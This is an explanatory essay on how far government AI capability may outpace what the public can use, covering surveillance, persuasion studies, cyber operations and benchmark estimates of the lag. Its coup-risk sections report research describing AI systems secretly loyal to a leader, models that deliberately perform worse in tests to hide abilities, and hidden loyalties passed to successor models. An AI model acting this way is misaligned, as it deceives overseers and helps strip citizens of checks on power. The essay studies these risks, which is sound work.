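# Keeping government AI capability in proportion to what the public can use

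## What it means to keep government and public AI in proportion

In late June 2026, OpenAI offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration would let it release Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. As O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, the government could vet these systems and a few chosen firms could work with them, while the general public had to wait.

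The capability gap is the difference between the AI a government can use and the AI the public can use. The public here means everyone outside the executive branch and its chosen partners, such as citizens, firms, universities, the press and opposition parties. A private company that the government has approved counts as part of the government. Courts and legislatures are harder to place because they belong to the state but also check the executive, and for some arguments they count as part of the public. Some writers argue that a large gap would remove the checks that restrain governments, and that governments should keep it small or brief. Others answer that security requires a lead, or that a government that falls behind is the greater danger.

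The company that built a model often runs it internally for months before anyone outside sees it (internal deployment), so a government can have much more capable AI than its citizens and still be behind its own suppliers.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. A helpful-only model is a version that follows instructions with few or no safeguards.

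In a staged release, a company gives a model first to selected organisations, its trusted partners, and later to the public. Until the middle of 2026, American companies chose these partners themselves. That July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate the choice (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

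An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, anyone can download. Users can run it on their own hardware and modify it. Open weights set a minimum for what the public can use, because copies are hard to recall once people have them. That minimum may be fairly high. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. The minimum also depends on what AI labs choose to release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that Chinese labs now supply most developers who want open weights, and that American companies release theirs voluntarily and irregularly.

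### Four kinds of gap

A government can be ahead of the public in model quality, safeguards, quantity or knowledge, and it can lead in one without leading in the others.

A quality gap exists when the government can use a better model than the public can. Suppose a tax agency uses this month's frontier model while the accountants opposing it in disputes use last year's. The agency will find arguments that the accountants miss, and the accountants may not know why they keep losing.

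A safeguards gap can exist even when both sides have the same model. A citizen who asks the public version for a working attack on a hospital's network gets a refusal, while an intelligence agency with a helpful-only version gets the attack. Comparing test scores in mathematics or coding would not reveal the difference. A safeguards gap also doesn't have to be between the state and the public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes tiers of access, in which users of the most dangerous capabilities would have to prove who and where they are, while everything less dangerous would stay open to all. Users would not have to show allegiance to anyone, so in principle a critic of the government could meet the requirement.

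A quantity gap is a difference in computing power, and so in the number of copies of a model that each side can run. A legal aid clinic may pay for the same model as the police department it is suing, but run one copy on one case file while the department runs ten thousand on every file it has. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent system. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, so together they would match the output of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate concerns companies rather than governments, and it assumes that AI will get as much out of each computing operation as the human brain does. Nobody knows whether that will hold by 2030, but even a much smaller AI workforce would be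 far larger than any civil service.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, note that a model can give better answers when it spends more computing power on a single question. An agency with the same model as the public but a far larger budget may therefore in effect have a better one. They also report that better prompts, access to tools, and software that organises a model's work often improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, frequently for less than 1% of the original training cost. This favours the poorer side, because a university or a newspaper can afford these improvements if it has people who know how to make them.

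A knowledge gap exists when a government learns what AI has discovered before the public does. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency, urged an immediate move to stronger encryption after leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that an official would not name the companies and that the nature of the discovery remained unclear. Unlike that discovery, a separate and highly theoretical AI finding about cryptography had been made public earlier the same week, when Anthropic published it.

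This knowledge gap was mild. The government issued a warning instead of keeping quiet, and the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in *Feds*, Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA's guidance, aimed mainly at the most sensitive government networks, told operators which encryption methods to find and remove. Outsiders could act on this advice without being able to check the reasons for it.

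The distinctions matter because a measure that closes one gap can leave another open. Publishing a model's weights closes the safeguards gap for that model, because users can then remove its safeguards, but it does little for a student who has no data centre to run the model in.

### Why proportion is not equality

States already hold weapons that their citizens do not, and free countries have long lived with this. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, governments have exclusive powers in the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement, and can be expected to use frontier AI in all of these. No citizen runs a signals intelligence service, so it is hard to say what it would mean for citizens to have equal AI for that purpose.

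Citizens with the same AI models as the government would still have less power, because they would not have the government's records. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James C. Scott. It holds that a government can regulate only what it can measure, so it creates systems such as registers of births and deaths and financial reporting rules. Advanced AI would let a government analyse the resulting records, and live streams of data, in far finer detail than officials can now.

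Proportion is better judged by what people outside the executive can still do. They need to be able to find out how the government uses its AI, challenge that use in court or in public, and refuse to take part in it. Existing inequalities of force have been tolerable partly because tanks need crews and crews can disobey. Worries about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters, start from the loss of that restraint. By this standard, a six-month lead could be harmless in weather forecasting and serious in code-breaking. The drawback is that a legislature can write a number of months into a statute much more easily than it can write "enough to keep the checks working".

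### Four versions of the claim

The strongest version is parity, meaning that the public should be able to use whatever the government can use. Hardly anyone argues for it without reservation. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, an issue of a gun-rights newsletter, probably comes nearest. It argues that as technology becomes more dangerous, the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the right to bear arms, becomes a better model for technological freedom than the First, which protects speech. It reads the Second Amendment as embracing the view that dangerous technology should be decentralised and that the good results will deal with the bad ones. This principle supports spreading technology widely but doesn't require that citizens have an equivalent of every model the state has.

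Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made a balance-of-power case for wide access but exempts biological threats from it, according to a critic's account in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. The critic takes the exemption as proof that the strategy cannot be reliable for cyberattacks either. That doesn't follow, because someone can consistently believe that defenders will keep up in software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in a day, and that attack is cheaper or easier than defence in biology. The exemption does show that Zuckerberg's position falls short of parity. The "right to compute" laws that the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding computational liberty in America* recommends to American states also fall short of parity. They restrain governments from deciding who may use computing power but don't limit how much of it a government can buy.

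A weaker demand is to limit the government's lead, so that it is never so far ahead that nobody else could counter it. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, takes a similar position in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026): "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He rejects a future in which only the government and a few labs have advanced AI, and he compares present fears with the McCarthy period, when there really were Soviet spies but the threat did not justify the loss of liberty. He also wants investment in safeguards, and he does not ask for parity. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly warns of exclusive access, in which a few people can use a capability that others cannot match, and recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders.

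None of this determines how large a lead the government may have. One test discussed among AI safety writers is that each new generation of AI should improve on the last by so little that its owner could not defeat everyone else using the previous generation. The test has the right form, but nobody has a way to run it in advance. The Manhattan Institute's proposal is more practical. American labs would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, and in exchange would receive legal protection for cooperating on security. This could limit how far the public trails the frontier, though the proposal is meant to help America compete, chiefly with China, rather than to restrain government.

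A third position limits how long the government can have a model before the public does. The James Madison Institute reports that Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier suggest labs share models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, a few weeks before public release if the models have materially new capabilities. The government would use that time to identify threats and coordinate a response. As reported, their aim is to help the government prepare, and its short lead is more a by-product than a principle. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 similarly provides for vetting of up to 30 days. O'Brien quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

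A time limit caps the size of a lead only if the pace of progress stays roughly constant. A month's head start matters little when models improve slowly, but it could matter a great deal if AI comes to do most AI research, as *AI-Enabled Coups* describes as plausible. Public release also closes only the gap in model quality, since the government may keep its helpful-only version and its data centres.

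The narrowest version would require parity only for the bodies that check the executive. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, comes closest to proposing it. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, one of the measures she favoured was making sure that multiple branches of government have the best AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends something less, technical capacity within both the executive and the legislature, which a parliament could achieve by hiring good staff. Hadshar's version covers few people, and it would leave the press and opposition parties with whatever AI the market provided, however far behind they fell. But it would require courts and legislatures to match the executive fully, when by Forethought's account legislatures now often lack both the access and the capacity to oversee government AI.

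### The narrow corridor

Most of these positions assume that liberty depends on a balance between the state and the rest of society. Bullock and colleagues build their paper on a well-known version of this idea, the "narrow corridor", which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described in 2019. A state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan" (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state), and one strong enough to suppress society is a "despotic Leviathan". Liberty lasts only between these two conditions, and a country stays there when state and society grow stronger together, with society resisting overreach while demanding effective government, and the state becoming more capable without escaping control.

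Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. People need a strong state for public goods but want a limited one for their freedom. Both the state and social groups keep trying to expand their power. The point of balance differs between societies, so countries cannot simply copy each other's institutions. Technology can also shift the balance from outside. They cite Van Noort's argument that manufacturing employment made mass mobilisation more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against elites. Democratic states adapted with social security and collective bargaining. On this account, a change in the economy or technology can undo free institutions, because they do not enforce themselves.

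AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state much greater powers of surveillance and control. It could also spread to individuals and private groups until they overwhelm the state's authority, or until citizens see little reason to accept a government less capable than the organisations around it. Bullock and colleagues examine three ways these pressures could act: through the automation of decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, through changes in the structure of agencies, and through changes in how citizens' wishes reach the government. They consider future systems that would do at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure where any country stands.

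Under this framework, a small capability gap does not guarantee safety. If public access grows quickly and the state's competence does not, the gap shrinks, but the country may be heading for the absent Leviathan. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use some capabilities, as with advanced biotechnology, so they are not arguing for parity.

It is less useful for deciding how large a lead is too large. AI is one source of society's power, alongside votes, unions, courts, money and people's willingness to protest in the street. A country with independent judges and a well-funded press could probably live with a gap that would be dangerous where both are already weak.

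## How a government lead could weaken the checks on power

A ruler who wants to break the law usually needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to administer them, and workers have to pay the taxes that fund them, and any of these people can refuse. The case against a large government lead in AI starts from the possibility that AI could replace them, so that their refusal would no longer constrain the ruler.

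Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, gives an example from Ghana in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers there once took power by force, but they still needed everyone else to make the country work, and discontent with their rule spread so widely that they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government.

AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers would free a ruler from depending on them, even if every citizen had AI just as good. His opponents could still use courts, elections, newspapers and their own AI to find out what he was doing and organise against him. A capability gap would add a second danger, because a ruler whose government had far better AI than anyone else could outargue, outplan and hack whoever still resisted.

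The point about taxpayers is the most speculative. Forethought compares AI with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on taxing the public. A state that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies might lose its financial reason to keep citizens prosperous. But Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, probably because its institutions were already strong.

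### Loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, political strategy, persuasion and hacking. They describe three things that would make a coup easier: AI that is openly loyal to one leader or small group, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

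They call open loyalty to a leader "singular loyalty", and they don't expect it by default because armies and ministries would face pressure to buy systems that obey the law. But heads of state have real authority and obvious reasons to want obedient systems. The law is also often unclear in the cases where obedience matters most, such as a dispute between a president and a court over what is legal. In a war or a pandemic, fewer people would examine what the government was installing. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI across the executive branch to put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him proceed.

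A secretly loyal AI system would, like a spy, appear to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and his co-authors think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one, though an official or a foreign power could also do it. In 2025 they judged that nobody could easily build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without other people noticing, because it took a lot of skilled human work. If AI takes over the work of building AI, there may be nobody left to notice, and one compromised generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next until some were in use in the army or the civil service.

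Exclusive access depends directly on a lead, and it is dangerous even if the army and the civil service use no AI. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

The danger of a government lead in AI depends on how many people have access to the better model, as well as on how large the lead is. Suppose 100,000 civil servants use a model that the public can't get. Any of them might notice an abuse and report it. If only six people around the president can use that model, the public is no further behind, but the danger is much greater because the rest of the government is now behind as well.

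Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. A head of state with better advice than anyone else could use it to get loyal systems into the armed forces and to judge whether they were loyal enough. A company executive with the best AI researchers could hide a loyalty that outsiders' weaker tools would miss. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. A secretly loyal model could give its master full help while deliberately performing worse for everyone else, so that only he could use its full abilities even though the whole country appeared to share it. Comparing the government's model with the public's would not reveal this, because they would be the same model.

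Davidson told AXRP that a lead matters most for what scholars call an executive coup, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power one by one. Mature democracies have resisted executive coups less well than military ones. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and more recently Hungary. Executive coups are long political struggles in which courts, parties and the press push back, so a leader who had powerful AI and could deny similar AI to his opponents would gain an advantage at every stage.

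### Barak's obedient bureaucracy

Boaz Barak's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) makes a related argument that requires much less AI. Barak works at OpenAI but was writing for himself. Authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to watch their citizens. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. The Soviet KGB went through several purges to keep its staff loyal. An AI bureaucracy would be loyal to whoever controlled its training or instructions, and it would not leak documents or disobey an illegal order.

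Barak gives the example of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. If AI replaced its workforce, the agency's leaders could open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale, and each investigation might look proper. A human auditor who follows the news may work out what the people on her list have in common. A language model begins each task without that background and keeps nothing when the task ends, so it could behave well in every case and still take part in persecution. Training it to refuse illegal orders therefore might not help.

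The model's lack of memory is partly a design choice. An agency could give its AI the full list of past investigations and tell it to look for political bias. The leaders in Barak's example would not want to do this, so the check would have to come from outside the agency.

Barak thinks current models can do, or nearly do, much of the tax agency's work. The government also wouldn't need robots, because it already has police and prisons. Forethought adds that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected laws against chosen people without passing new ones.

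A government could do all of this without having better AI than the public. A tax agency could persecute people with the same model that its victims use to fill in their returns. Equal AI would help the victims only if people outside the agency could see its records. A newspaper could then search thousands of audits for a pattern. Outsiders can't see the records of classified work. As Barak points out, Americans might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its documents in 2013.

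### Surveillance

Economists have measured what surveillance AI does for a government, using data from China, where local authorities buy facial recognition on a large scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police forces and other public security bodies signed 28,023 of the contracts with those firms.

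When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity normally varies, its purchases of public security AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when based only on unrest that local weather could predict.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduces unrest. Places buy it because they have unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to predict unrest. An algorithm selected the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same protest-friendly conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI.

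Protest-friendly weather was associated with a smaller increase in unrest in prefectures with more public security AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of this AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather was associated with a 0.92-standard-deviation increase in unrest. Each additional standard deviation of AI reduced that figure by 0.23, or about a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security.

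Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so something else about the prefectures that bought a lot of AI might explain the result. The economists tested several candidates, including past unrest and the career ambitions of local officials, and none explained it. The basic estimate for AI alone falls just short of the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, though it passes once the economists control for population. They also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

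Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments that bought AI hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of those they did hire worked at desks. This is far from a police force without people, but it is a step towards having fewer people who could refuse an order.

The same four economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import AI from China (summarised in Beraja's slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*). This suggests that the tools are spreading to governments with few checks, but it does not show whether the tools reduce protest there.

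The Chinese police bought their AI from commercial firms and did not need better AI than everyone else. Two years after a firm won its first contract of this kind, it had produced about 49% more software, including products for private customers. The police also had cameras, data and the power to arrest people, which the public lacked. One police department's contract called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

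Language models extend this kind of surveillance from faces to writing. Windows on Theory cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that models can identify anonymous writers on a large scale. Reading everything people write could also be cheap. Suppose a government wanted to read what each of 330 million people wrote in a day, and allowed 10,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) per person. That is about 7,500 words each, or 3.3 trillion tokens in all. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $3.3 million a day, or about $1.2 billion a year. At ten cents, it would cost about $120 million a year.

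A person would need about half an hour to read 7,500 words, so doing the same job by hand would take 165 million hours a day, or more than 20 million people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is about 6% of the population, six times the share who served as informants in East Germany. At $30,000 a year each, their wages would total about $620 billion a year.

This calculation leaves out a lot. The government would first have to get the messages, many of which are encrypted or held by companies that can demand a warrant. It would also have to store them and pay for whatever the model wrote about them. Connecting different people's messages, which provides much of the intelligence value, would take many more tokens. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 330,000 false alarms a day, and checking each for half an hour would take more than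 20,000 full-time staff. A government that mainly wanted to frighten people might not bother to check. A simple filter could also lower the cost by discarding most messages before the model read them. The comparison with human readers overstates AI's advantage, because police states never read everything and relied instead on informants and on people's fear that someone might be listening.

Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a large state could afford it, and sorting messages doesn't require a frontier model. So the government's lead over the public adds very little to the harm from surveillance, which comes almost entirely from the government having AI and access to data.

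### Persuasion

When an interviewer asked Davidson how much evidence there was that AI could help someone take power, he pointed to studies of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that has appeared since, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and they compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

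The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best of the experts could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

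| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

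Hackenburg and his colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the volume of text it produced. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place, the AI still won by about 4 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over these coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or not, predicted how persuasive it was. Whether participants thought a partner had made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

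When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered about policy. The human persuaders' effect on this group was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas a government would have to get voters to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with an AI.

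These experiments compare AI with people, so they show what might happen if a government had persuasive AI and its opponents had none, but not what happens when one side has a better model than the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more than its size or any tailoring to the individual. If that holds, an opposition party with last year's model would lose little in each conversation. It would lose more from having less money to run conversations. Because the effects fade, the side that can talk to people repeatedly may have the advantage, so the number of conversations each side can run probably matters more than the quality of its model.

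Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A government that could pressure those companies might gain the same power without a lead in AI capability.

### Cyber operations

When hackers use AI, most of the harm comes from their having better AI than the defender. A defender with equally good AI can search for the same flaws and repair them, but one without it may not know that the flaws exist.

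Forethought worries most about an army that has replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous machines. A small group with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else might be able to disable some of the machines and take control of others. If AI from a single company had designed most of the machines in a hurry, many might share the same weaknesses. Militaries are already vulnerable to hacking, but the report accepts that the systems of 2025 were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to bring about a coup. The danger depends on both military automation and a lead in cyber capabilities, so preventing either would remove most of it.

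In this case, the lead that matters is over other parts of the state. In one scenario, a president whose plans the legislature opposes uses his exclusive cyber capabilities against his own armed forces. Better AI for ordinary citizens would do little to stop him, but it would help if the people who defend military systems had AI as good as his. The report recommends giving such capabilities to defenders of critical systems first.

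A government with a lead in AI could do damage well before any army is automated, for example by hacking the files of a newspaper or an opposition party. Equal access to AI would not fully protect these targets, because a party office with the same model as an intelligence agency but no security staff will be slow to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds. Forethought bases this argument on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, without data like that on facial recognition and persuasion.

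### Overseers who cannot check what they are shown

Courts, legislative committees and independent auditors can restrain a government only if they can tell what its AI does. Forethought worries that auditors could miss a secret loyalty in a model because they have weaker AI than the organisation they are auditing, or because the organisation does not let them see enough of the model's internal workings and training data. It expects detection methods to improve and does not assume that hiding such a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

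Secrecy and a government lead in AI quality are separate obstacles to oversight. If an agency refuses to hand over its records, an auditor can't inspect them even with the best model in the world. A legislature can reduce that secrecy by law, without buying any AI. The lead in quality matters when the auditor has every record but only a weak model, which may miss a hidden loyalty.

An overseer might also borrow the strongest AI from the organisation under investigation. If that AI had a secret loyalty, the audit would be worthless. Several developers with similarly capable AI could check one another's systems, which is one of the report's reasons for opposing a single centralised AI project.

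Overseers may not know that a lead exists. When the report appeared, nothing required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests. A lead is even harder to detect when the work is classified. Barak nevertheless argues in Windows on Theory that AI can scale up oversight just as it can scale up surveillance. A committee with a few staff could use it to read far more of an agency's records than before, if the agency had to supply them.

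### Where the argument is weakest

A government could do much of the harm described above without a lead in AI capability. With ordinary commercial models, a large store of personal data and few legal limits, it could watch its citizens and punish its critics selectively. Closing the capability gap would not stop this. *AI-Enabled Coups* is consistent with this point, because it treats singular loyalty as a danger separate from exclusive access, so the report is only partly a case for equal access.

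The existing checks may also hold. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law, are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be the same, so a president who wanted their help in an executive coup would be very unlikely to get it. But he says automation would put the loyalty of the armed forces in question again. Under current law, he says, it might be legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief.

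He also thinks a small part of the force could be enough for a coup. Drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, he says soldiers in a coup join whichever side they believe the others have already joined. On that view, if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, the 10% could win. But whether the 90% would do nothing depends on their design, which lawmakers can influence. Replacing soldiers would also take years and large budgets, which would give lawmakers time to act. Forethought answers that military competition could make the risk of a coup seem theoretical next to the risk of falling behind a rival, especially in a war.

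The most serious difficulty is that the coup analysis assumes, as it plainly states, AI far beyond anything that existed when it appeared. All three risk factors depend on such systems, and singular and secret loyalty also depend on armies and governments deploying them. The analysis responds that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that several dangerous capabilities could arrive at about the same time once AI can improve itself, so rules written after that might come too late.

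Events since April 2025 give the forecast some support. The report predicted that companies would withhold advanced hacking capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and in June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group, with the government's permission. It also listed persuasion as a dangerous capability, and AI now beats expert humans at persuading people in text. But the report describes a leader whose AI wins him landslide elections. An effect of 1.9 points several months later falls far short of that, and changing a stranger's mind about a policy is a very different task from outmanoeuvring a supreme court.

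Venezuela and Hungary lost many of their checks on power without advanced AI. This makes it more believable that a determined leader could weaken the checks elsewhere, but it also makes it hard to say how much a lead in AI would add. The case for a large effect rests mainly on machines replacing soldiers and AI replacing the people who build AI, neither of which has happened yet on any scale. Defence budgets would probably show that soldiers were being replaced, but a company could replace its researchers without telling anyone.

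## Measuring the gap between government and public AI

No organisation regularly publishes a figure for the gap between the AI a government uses and the AI its citizens can use. Anyone who wants one has to estimate it from measurements made for other reasons, usually to compare companies with each other or China with the United States. These measurements work fairly well for differences in model quality and much less well for differences in safeguards, quantity and knowledge. They work worst when a handful of officials use a model that outsiders have never heard of, which is also when the danger of a coup is greatest.

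### Dating a lead

The simplest measure is the time between a government's first use of a model and the public's. GPT-5.6 Sol went to government-approved customers in late June 2026, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the model's public release to 9 July. By this measure, the approved customers led the public by about two weeks.

The government may have had access to a model for longer than the public, because official testers can see it before any customer does. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer version. The newer version became the first AI to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Both versions had the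 same name, so comparing models by name would have missed this difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures how much better the newer model is, which dates don't show. It puts models on a common scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. Its later estimate, which starts from the first reasoning models in September 2024, is 14 points a year. At either of the two more recent rates, a one-month lead equals a little over one point.

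On that basis, the two-week lead with GPT-5.6 Sol comes to about half a point. The model's score is 161, with a 90% confidence interval from 158.7 to 164.4, so the index is far too imprecise to detect such a short lead. A government's lead would probably have to last several months to show up clearly.

Even a clear lead on the index may matter less in practice than it appears to. In November 2026 the two top models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried these two and four other models on its own real work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch also changed how it calculates the index that month, so it is safer not to mix scores from before and after the change.

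The index covers only models with enough public test results. In the data behind a study by Epoch AI, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician appears as unreleased and has no score. A model that a government kept entirely to itself would not appear at all.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most citizens can pay for a closed frontier model, so they may have no lag in quality once a company releases one. The lag of open-weight models matters to anyone who can't count on a company's permission to use its model, such as a firm in a dispute with the government, because it measures how far behind they would be if they lost access to closed models.

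For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed models. It counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples Epoch drew from its data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The longer figure fits the index's trend of 14 or 15 points a year, since a gain of 8 points at that rate takes between six and seven months.

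The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups then compared it with closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short cyber tasks and a few long simulated attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing centre CAISI, also covers software, science and mathematics. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), used the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The last row below is calculated from Epoch's scores, on the stricter test.

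| Measure | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
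| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

So the same model was anywhere from three to seven months behind on the day of its release. AISI treats its long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker does.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until a new open-weight model arrives and then drops. An average of four months doesn't show this variation. On the stricter reading of Epoch's scores, the best open-weight model was about eight months behind by late July 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights its maker Moonshot had promised for the end of that month, cut the lag to about five months.

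Most published estimates of the lag are probably too low, and Epoch gives two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. CAISI's results fit the first reason. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a well-known public software benchmark (75 to 87) and by 19 points on a private benchmark that CAISI wrote (42 to 61). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding.

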